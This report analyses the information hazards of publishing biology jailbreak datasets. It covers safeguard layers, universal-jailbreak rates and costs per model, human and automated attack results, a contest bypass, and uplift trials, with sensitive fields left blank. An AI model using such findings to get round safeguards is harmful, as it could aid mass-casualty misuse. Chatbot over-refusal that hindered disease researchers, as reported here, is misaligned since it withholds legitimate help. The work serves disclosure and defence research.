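# Publishing Jailbreak Datasets on Biological Topics: Information Hazards and Responsible Disclosure

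## What is a jailbreak dataset, and why is biology a special case?

A jailbreak dataset is a collection of harmful questions, prompts that get an AI model to answer them, the model's answers, or scores for those answers. Researchers use these datasets to test and improve the protections around AI models. When a dataset covers biological weapons, the material that helps a company fix its model, and helps outsiders check whether the model was weak, may also help someone who wants to hurt people. Such risks, which come from spreading true information, are called information hazards.

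### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can provide a great deal of information about biology, including some that their developers do not want everybody to have. Developers use safeguards to stop models from helping with harm. Xander Davies leads the safeguards team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. In a talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, he defined safeguards as technical controls that model providers put in place to reduce risk. They usually come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Filters scan what the user sends and what the model is about to reply. Developers can also search past conversations for signs of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. OpenAI described roughly this arrangement in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

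A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so whoever has one does not need to find a new jailbreak for each request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the non-profit testing group FAR.AI, compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key.

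Reports use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without knowing which threshold was used. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), requires a jailbreak to work on about three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also considers the quality of the answers, and the universal jailbreaks it describes produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. To earn OpenAI's reward for breaking GPT-5.5, a single prompt had to succeed on all five of the company's biology questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

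### The five pieces of a dataset

A full jailbreak dataset contains harmful questions, attack prompts, the model's answers, grading rubrics and scores. The record below is an invented example with its sensitive fields left blank.

| Field | Record B-014 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Model A, which its developer hosts |
| Harmful question | [blank]; topic label: biology |
| Attack prompt | [blank]; label: AP-07 |
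| Model's answer | [blank]; about 900 words |
| Grading rubric | [blank]; ten points that a harmful answer would contain |
| Scores | Question alone: refused. Question with AP-07: compliance 0.90, relevance 0.95, rubric 0.60; verdict: successful bypass. AP-07 across the whole biology set: 58 of 72 questions |

The harmful question is what the attacker wants answered. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 of these questions, 72 for each of five domains. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical questions where the information itself is dangerous. If a question is alarming only because of its stated purpose, removing that purpose makes it look harmless, so the group wanted technical questions that no rewording could make harmless. Two outside experts rated each one.

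The attack prompt is the text that carries out the jailbreak. It is separate from the question, and one attack prompt can be used with hundreds of questions, which is why AP-07 has its own label in the record. Combining a few attack prompts with many questions can also produce a large dataset. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a paper on training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, draws on a test set of 10,857 queries that come from only 20 jailbreak methods.

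The transcript consists of the attack prompt, the question and the answer. People worry most about the answer, which may be wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific, usable and relevant, but they did not directly check whether the science was right. "Successful bypass" in record B-014 therefore means that the safeguards failed, but it does not show whether the 900 words would have helped anyone.

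A rubric sets out what the grader should look for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades answers on a general standard of whether they legitimise or enable harm. Timm and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for every question. Each rubric is close to an answer key, because it lists the content that a harmful answer would include. Timm and colleagues compiled those lists from the answers of an already jailbroken model.

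Most readers see only a dataset's scores, which need careful interpretation. In FAR.AI's tests, three automated graders each score an answer from 0 to 1, and the answer counts as a bypass only if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the rubric. FAR.AI compared these verdicts with 600 human ones and found that they agreed in 89% of cases. The graders wrongly reported a bypass in 2.3% of the cases where there was none, but they missed 23.6% of the real bypasses overall and a third of those in biology. This method is therefore more likely to undercount biological bypasses than to overcount them.

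Maple and colleagues score the damage that an attack does. They put each question to a model twice, once plainly and once inside an attack prompt, and subtract:

*resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack*

They tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 264 questions on eleven kinds of harm. Under attack, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers. Those three may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the disguised questions or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The graders may also have erred. Scores from different groups can't be converted into one another either. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in 2026 that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

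Many collections hold only some of the five pieces. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing models with questions about crime, describes two well-known ones. WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. JailbreakBench has 100 questions, a growing public store of attacks and defences, a shared evaluation method and a leaderboard, but no separate category for biology. Both count as safety benchmarks, but a reader could use them for quite different things.

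### Who builds them, and for what

Academics made WMDP and JailbreakBench, and other academics use such sets to test new defences. Non-profit testers like FAR.AI build them to compare companies. Developers keep private ones. OpenAI reported that, on its own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from past rounds of testing to check that earlier fixes still work. Outsiders cannot check figures from a private set, but the set would be much less useful as a test if everyone could train on it.

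Governments do this work too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. Finally, hobbyists trade jailbreaks on forums and chat servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that many of them simply post their findings on X.

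Jailbreak datasets are most often used to measure safeguards, but they can also help repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that, with some methods, a few examples are enough for a defender to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and they want developers to share datasets for training filters, as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The datasets can also inform policy. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum level of robustness in the models they buy, and could spend scarce testing budgets on the weakest models and domains. An official drafting a purchasing rule can work from the scores, but an engineer training a filter needs the text of the prompts and perhaps of the answers. Most disputes about publication involve this difference in needs.

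### Why biology is harder

At worst, the misuse of biology could cause mass casualties. Maple and colleagues judged each category of harm by its worst realistic result instead of its typical one. They gave especially close scrutiny to "indiscriminate weapons", the category for weapons of mass casualty, because the worst outcomes there are catastrophic, hard to contain, and dependent on specialised knowledge. This dependence on knowledge matters for datasets because a page of text might supply what an attacker needs to know, though it would do little for one who lacks materials.

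It is uncertain how far models close that gap. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does a task with a model's help than with other resources. AISI found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a big effect, but a written plan is some way short of a weapon. AISI also reports, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it still switched on its stronger safeguards. The case for caution rests more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on proof that anyone is close to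 causing it.

Biology is also difficult because medicine relies on knowledge that could be used for harm. Developers can block everything that resembles material with no lawful purpose, but they can't block the study of pathogens that way. Digital Trends (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation that found this problem at two companies. OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A good biological dataset therefore also has to measure excessive refusal. Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written prompts that *Self-ReSET* uses, includes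 a score for how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The overlap with medicine has limits. When experts reviewed FAR.AI's technical questions, they largely agreed that the biological ones were clear cases of misuse, but they found the chemistry and explosives questions harder to judge. Biology seems to include some questions that hardly any legitimate researcher would need to ask, and many others that a doctor and an attacker might ask in the same words.

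Developers have responded by guarding biology more heavily than most other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also compared two leading models released six months apart, and found that an expert needed ten minutes to get biological answers from one and more than seven hours from the other. Working biological jailbreaks are therefore scarcer than most, and publishing one gives more help to people who would misuse it.

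### How robust the safeguards are in 2026

Leading models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In tests that FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026, across biology and four other domains, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 500 attacks chosen by an expert, 231 were universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Grok did better in biology, where ten of the expert's attacks were universal against the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak below $300 for each of Gemini and Grok and above $14,000 for Claude and GPT, assuming the attacker had FAR.AI's own tools. The tests left out attacks that adapt to their target, so a model that passed them may still be vulnerable. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces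 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, though getting a few such answers is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models remain far easier to break than well-defended hosted ones, and their developers cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

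### Three decisions after a bypass

Suppose record B-014 were real and a researcher had just completed it. She would have to decide whom to tell. The developer of Model A can fix the flaw, but AP-07 may also work on other companies' models, and a government may want to know that a widely used product gives out such answers. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Software security has worked this way for decades.

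A researcher can decide separately whether to publish each field of the dataset. She could publish the scores without the transcript, the questions without the attack prompt, or only a statement that a bypass exists.

She also has to decide when to publish. If she publishes before the repair, anyone can use the material against a model that is still vulnerable. If she waits, people go on relying on a safeguard she knows is broken. The three choices also constrain one another, because a company may accept her report only under a contract that forbids her to publish. Maple and colleagues treated every release decision for their benchmark as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. She can still fill in a field later if she leaves it blank now.

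## Which parts of an attack transcript could help someone cause harm?

Before the researcher with record B-014 can decide which fields to leave blank, she has to work out how each field could help a hostile reader. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this, including the term "information hazard". He defines it as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

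The definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a model's wrong answer falls outside it and may waste an attacker's time. But the researcher cannot tell from a verdict of "successful bypass" whether the model's 900-word answer is hazardous or wrong. She needs a biologist to check it, and showing it to one is itself a small disclosure.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

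Bostrom listed six ways in which information can travel and create risk. Four of them matter for a jailbreak dataset.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, which is called an idea hazard, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details and sometimes only needs to learn that something can be done.

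An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one that is already in print. A person who wants to do harm has to search among countless options, and a list of the ones that worry experts shortens the search. Bostrom therefore thought it was a mistake to assume that repeating public information is always harmless.

A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom had in mind bad role models and firms that imitate how a rival is organised, so applying the term to attack prompts broadens it somewhat. The term is still useful here because a person can copy and vary an attack prompt without knowing why it works.

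Secrecy can create attention hazards too. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller because Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Redaction can draw attention in the same way, on a smaller scale. If a researcher publishes 71 of her 72 biology questions and blacks out one, readers can tell which topic she found most alarming. She would reveal less by leaving out the whole category.

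### The adaptation to biology

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's definition to the life sciences. They argue that nobody can cleanly separate safe biological information from dangerous information, because so much of it is useful for both medicine and misuse. A text's danger also depends on who might read it.

If the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled groups, publishing an easy discovery helps defenders and adds little risk, because those groups probably know it already or would soon make it themselves. If there are many unskilled attackers instead, publishing the same discovery may give most of them something they could not have found alone. Chatbots make the second situation more relevant than it was in 2018, since a great many people use them and can paste in a working attack prompt without knowing any biology.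 Money, equipment and practical skill still limit what those people can do next.

Lewis and colleagues also offer rules of thumb for judging how hazardous a piece of information is. It is high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm someone could do with what is already widely available. When an attacker needs several pieces of information, the most hazardous is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. Information that makes up for something the attacker lacks, such as money or training, deserves particular care.

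Lewis and colleagues' most debatable rule is that uncertainty about how hazardous a text is should usually be a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. Applied strictly, this would keep nearly every biological transcript unpublished, since hardly anyone knows for sure how useful a given answer is to an attacker. Lewis and colleagues don't go that far. They accept that secrecy can leave defenders unprepared, and they add that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable.

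They also describe two historical cases in which publicity did harm without any technical detail. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. A headline announcing that a popular chatbot will explain biological weapons could have a similar effect, even if the researchers withheld every prompt and answer.

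### The five pieces compared

The table below applies these ideas to the five pieces of a dataset. The entries are rough judgements and assume the developer fixes the flaw after learning of it.

| Piece | Main hazard | Who could use it | For what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | Idea, attention | Someone who does not know what to ask | Choosing a line of enquiry, or putting the question to another model | Often years; repairing the model makes no difference |
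| Attack prompt | Template | Anyone who can copy and paste | Getting answers to many blocked questions | Until the repair; indefinitely against open-weight copies |
| Model's answer | Data, if correct | Someone with some training and access to materials | Carrying out a step or avoiding a mistake | As long as it is true and no defence exists |
| Grading rubric | Data, attention | Someone with several answers who cannot tell which is right | Checking and correcting a model's answers | As long as a correct answer |
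| Scores | Attention | Someone deciding where to try | Picking the weakest model or subject | Until the model changes; indefinitely for open-weight copies |

The model's answer is the most obvious danger, but the grading rubric can be nearly as harmful. A novice who asks several models the same question may get different replies and have no way to choose between them. A rubric that lists what a correct answer contains would let him choose. If the rubric came from a jailbroken model, as FAR.AI's did, it may contain that model's errors, but a reader could find some of them by comparing it with other answers.

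Harmful questions vary in how much useful information they contain. "How do I make a biological weapon?" contains none, but a specialist's technical question can reveal which obstacle the specialist considers important. Someone who has never worked in the field might not have known that the obstacle existed.

Publishing two pieces together can be worse than publishing either alone. Removing only the answer from a transcript does little good while the attack prompt still works, because readers can enter the prompt and the question into the model and get an answer themselves. With a question and its rubric, they can grade any model's answers. Only the scores contain no text to reuse, although readers may learn from them which model to try first.

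### How long each piece stays dangerous

Attack prompt AP-07 is probably the most dangerous thing the researcher has on the day she finds it. It is far less limited than one stored answer, because someone who had it could ask most of her biology questions, follow-up questions, and questions she never thought of.

Then the developer of Model A fixes the flaw. If the fix holds, AP-07 becomes almost useless against that model, and other researchers can study it to see what went wrong. But if the answer in the transcript was correct before the fix, it is still correct, and the developer cannot withdraw it from people who have read it. A ninety-day embargo can therefore make an attack prompt much safer to publish, but it does not make a correct biological answer any safer.

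AP-07 may remain useful to attackers even after Model A is fixed. It may still work on another company's model if nobody has told that company about it. A narrow fix may block the exact wording but miss a close variant, which the published prompt would help people find. If Model A is open-weight, anyone who kept the old files and can run them can keep using AP-07.

The case for never publishing jailbreaks for open-weight models is weaker than it looks, because many of those models are easy to break anyway and one more prompt may give an attacker nothing new. An old model also becomes less attractive to attackers when more capable ones are available. Publication does the most damage when the open-weight model is both unusually capable and unusually hard to break.

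The hazard from an answer also changes over time, but more slowly, and it can fall or rise. It can fall when a new treatment makes a threat less serious or a specialist's trick becomes common knowledge. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more dangerous if it depends on a technique that is about to get much cheaper, and they give the example of published genomes, which matter more as it becomes easier to build organisms from scratch. They advise judging the likely future hazard as well as the present one. Since a published answer can't be taken back, that means asking a biologist how useful the text would be to an attacker in ten years.

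### What the reader could have found anyway

Most chatbot answers about biology repeat things that are already in books, so much depends on what a hostile reader would have had without the transcript. This is the question of counterfactual availability. The formula below is only an illustration of how it affects the risk, and nobody can measure its terms with any precision:

*added risk = chance that a capable hostile reader uses the text × rise in the chance of success × harm*

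A hypothetical transcript contains two passages. One is a fact about a pathogen that appears in every textbook on the subject. The other is an expert's correction of an error that usually ruins the work at some stage. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded, and a capable attacker without the transcript has a 2% chance of success.

| | Textbook fact | Expert's correction |
|---|---|---|
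| Chance that a capable hostile reader uses the text | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of success with the text | 2.01% | 12% |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.01 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Harm if the attack succeeds | 10,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| Added risk | 0.01 expected deaths | 1 expected death |

For the textbook fact, the product is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.01. For the correction, it is 0.001 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 1. The correction adds a hundred times as much risk, even though only a tenth as many capable attackers would use it.

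The textbook fact may well look more dangerous to a layman than the correction, because it might name a feared disease while the correction might read like a dull remark about procedure. A researcher who redacts by searching for alarming words could remove the textbook fact and publish the correction.

Repeating information that is already public can still add risk, and the amount varies. In this example, the textbook fact adds a little because the transcript saves the attacker some searching. If a model collected forty such facts from forty sources and put them in a sensible order, it would save the attacker more searching, even if the text contained nothing new. Publicity can also raise the first term of the formula, which is how the formula would reflect an attention hazard.

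Publishing the expert's correction in a transcript also adds much less if a widely available model already gives it to anyone who asks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer made this kind of comparison before releasing Beam. It tested whether Beam would help novices more than the existing model Kimi K3 when they planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The developer read the result as a slight safety advantage for Beam, but the result was not statistically significant, and the trial was small, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. The developer used it as only one input to its judgement of the risk.

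Even with large trials of this kind, if every developer compares its new model only with the last one somebody else released, each release may add only a little while the total keeps growing. Adding a fixed comparison, such as what people can do with an ordinary internet search, helps.

The middle term of the formula is also easy to misread. An attack depends on much more than laboratory skill, so a model that makes people five times better at a laboratory task does not make an attack five times as likely to succeed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody has observed this relationship, but the forecast gives some idea of how much informed people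 discount a laboratory result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models did very well on written biology tests. In a piece for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far recalls that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

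*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each person worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols.

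Five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

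Other measures suggest that the AI models gave some help. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the team divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

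After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's plain-language summary, accordingly describes the trend as positive but not statistically significant.

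The logs and surveys give some idea of why the effect was modest. The models often gave wrong details on the task that required the most analysis, and the novices were unlikely to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description.

The models in the trial ran with their filters, known as safety classifiers, switched off. The participants were therefore more like someone who has used a jailbreak to get past those filters than like an ordinary customer.

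Participants in the trial did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, as an attacker would, and some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. An outside advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board.

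### A study of biology on the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that required no lab work. They gave novices eight sets of difficult test questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most did one task under one of the two conditions.

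With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The study's main measure gives a figure of 4.16 times (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which appears to be an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Those experts used the internet without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Overall, the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

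AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise. People without AI scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key published paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If they are right, the result is an example of counterfactual availability, since the models added little for people who already had the right source. The explanation is uncertain because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise and the models refused some requests.

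The study is also relevant to the example of the expert's correction. AI access raised the share of responses with a major error correction by 37 percentage points but made no significant difference to how often people did independent research. Although participants valued explanations most and only 12% named error detection as the most useful kind of help, Zhang and colleagues think that correction may explain more of the improvement than explanation does. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interval around the 37 points is very wide, from about 6 to 67, and the team used AI to classify the responses. Still, it is a reason to look closely at the parts of a transcript where a model points out a user's mistake.

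Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safeguards than their evidence supports. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and they infer that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. But some of these participants may never have encountered a safeguard, because many of the questions were scientific test items that a developer might reasonably let a model answer.

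Zhang and colleagues describe their own paper as an attention hazard in its impact statement, because it publicizes that models can raise people with little training to expert level on some tasks. They published it anyway, arguing that hiding the result would obscure a rapidly changing risk and hold back better training, access controls and government oversight. Their other reason was that they had left out operational detail and concentrated on aggregate results.

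The second reason addresses data hazards well but does less about the hazard they named, because the headline finding draws the attention. Their decision therefore depends on the first reason, that defenders gain more from the warning than attackers do. That seems plausible for a general finding about models already in wide use, which any interested attacker could try. It would be much harder to defend for a transcript that contains a working prompt.

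### What the studies can say about a leaked transcript

The two studies measured different things, so their results can both be true. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work in a laboratory. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If so, both studies may have left out the people who would find a transcript most useful.

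Both also used models from 2025, so neither shows how much a newer one would help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable models keep most of their competence when jailbroken, so a researcher should not assume that a jailbreak has made the answer much worse.

The participants could question a model, but someone reading a leaked transcript can't ask a follow-up question or show it a photograph of a failed experiment, and the transcript may not cover the point where the reader gets stuck. A transcript may still be more useful than a chatbot session in some ways, because a specialist may have written the question and picked the best of many answers. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that they failed to draw out the models' best answers. Someone with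 a good transcript would not have to do this. Neither the 1.4 from the laboratory nor the 4.16 from the computer tasks measures how useful record B-014 would be to an attacker. A trial could estimate that by giving a third group a transcript on a harmless topic and no access to a model, but neither study had such a group.

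## What is lost when the details are withheld?

Suppose the researcher with record B-014 publishes only one sentence, which says that Model A gave dangerous help with biology. Readers can't check the claim, and other developers can't use it to train a filter. Model A's developer can dismiss it, and an official can't tell how worried to be. Each of these problems is a reason for openness, but fixing them requires publishing different fields of the record.

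### Checking the claim

When a paper redacts a model's answer, readers have to trust that the model really answered, that the answer was right, and that a search engine would not have done as well. A well-known classroom exercise shows how misplaced that trust can be.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes one hour of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without a scientific background and some instructors formed three groups of three or four and asked chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. Anyone with graduate training in science sat out. The groups reported that the chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods, and suggested ways to obtain materials and expertise. They got most of these answers without a jailbreak. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make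 pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as someone credibly identified such agents.

That is a lot to conclude from an hour of chatbot use. The students did no laboratory work and ran out of time before they could go through a method step by step with a chatbot. Soice and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, calling the study a qualitative classroom exercise that lacked repeated prompts and detailed records. They based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour, so critics can question the design but have no full set of transcripts to check.

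The bigger problem is that no group worked with a search engine alone. The students using chatbots could also search on their own devices, so nobody can tell what the chatbots contributed. The viruses and methods were already in the scientific literature. A group with only a search engine might have produced the same list, or very little. Complete transcripts would not have resolved this, because they would have shown only what the chatbots wrote.

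Three later studies added a comparison group of people who used the internet without AI: AISI's study of virology plans, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks. Readers can judge the findings from each study's design, group sizes and confidence intervals without seeing any dangerous answers.

The 2023 paper balanced risk and proof poorly. It named the viruses and outlined the routes, which might help a hostile reader, but it had no detailed records to offer a sceptic. Soice and colleagues thought the risk tolerable because none of the viruses was likely to cause a pandemic even if someone released it. Elsewhere they calculate that releasing one of them would kill a million people on average, even if it had only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic and was far less deadly than it once was. Both statements can be true, but the calculation shows that a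 low chance of a pandemic does not make publication safe. They could have argued instead that their paper added little to what was already in print, though it did collect that information in one place and advertise it.

A claim about record B-014 is harder to check than a trial because it concerns what one model wrote on one occasion, so somebody has to read the answer. The usual suggestion, that a few independent experts read it in private and vouch for it, is reasonable, but experts disagree. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience described such a review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). His company and Microsoft had written a report on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. Information was removed from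 the report until every reviewer was satisfied, so the most cautious could have outsized influence.

One expert's verdict on a transcript partly reflects how nervous that expert is, so it would help to ask several experts and publish how much they disagreed.

Full publication would let biologists compare a chatbot's advice with the literature and catch mistakes, but they still could not test whether an attacker would succeed with it. Similarly, Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the suspect designs in a laboratory to see whether they would be good weapons.

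### Testing and training filters

People who build defences need real attacks to test them against. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human testers who attacked several defences over multiple messages succeeded more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. The human testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it. A defender who had only automated attacks would have thought these defences many times better than they were. The researchers released 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreaks so that others could build stronger defences.

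Defenders apparently use public jailbreaks. John V, a leader of the hacker collective BT6, says that security start-ups copy material from a chat server with about 40,000 members to build their products. He has an interest in saying so because he promotes the server, but it would be surprising if start-ups ignored the material there.

Those who favor withholding the details reply that defenders can get examples privately or make their own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the company trained on prompts and answers written largely by Claude. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks on a model, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

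In the next test, in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. By the end of the week, after about 3,700 hours of work by 339 people, four participants had passed all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automated grader told participants whether they had succeeded and Anthropic left the filters unchanged. Still, Anthropic learned things from the participants that it had not learned from its machine-generated tests, and it did so without publishing a transcript.

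A large developer can get good data in private, but a university group or a small company usually can't run a contest on this scale and has to rely on others to share theirs. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for openness by default, with controlled access only where there is a very specific need. A working jailbreak for biological weapons surely meets that test. But his rule would require anyone who withholds something to explain why, and a researcher who had to justify each blank field would probably leave fewer of them.

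Testing also takes far fewer examples than training. *ClearHarm*, a public dataset from FAR.AI, has 179 questions about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, which FAR.AI considers enough to evaluate a model but not to train one. A defender can combine such questions with her own attacks without seeing anyone else's transcripts. When developers keep their data private, the greatest loss to outsiders is therefore examples for training.

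### The dispute over contest data

Anthropic's contest also produced a public demand for its data. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had passed about four of the eight levels when a website fault let him reach the end by resubmitting an old answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* mentioned the fault at the time. Anthropic fixed it and said nobody had won yet.

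In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny says he saw no reason to start again and asked whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". The company added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. He replied that he would take part only if it released the data, and he did not enter the contest.

Several of his reasons have little to do with security. He believes that people who contribute to a shared effort deserve to see its results, and he regards jailbreaking as a matter of free information and free speech. He also argues, more practically, that developers have too few researchers to find all the ways a model can fail, so they depend on outsiders who learn from one another. And he thinks guardrails do little for real-world safety, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model.

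The last argument is less convincing for biology than for most subjects. A weaker model may be easy to jailbreak, but it may also be less able to help with difficult science. This gives an attacker a reason to want the stronger model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If those reports are right, some people would use a published prompt and do not already have everything they need.

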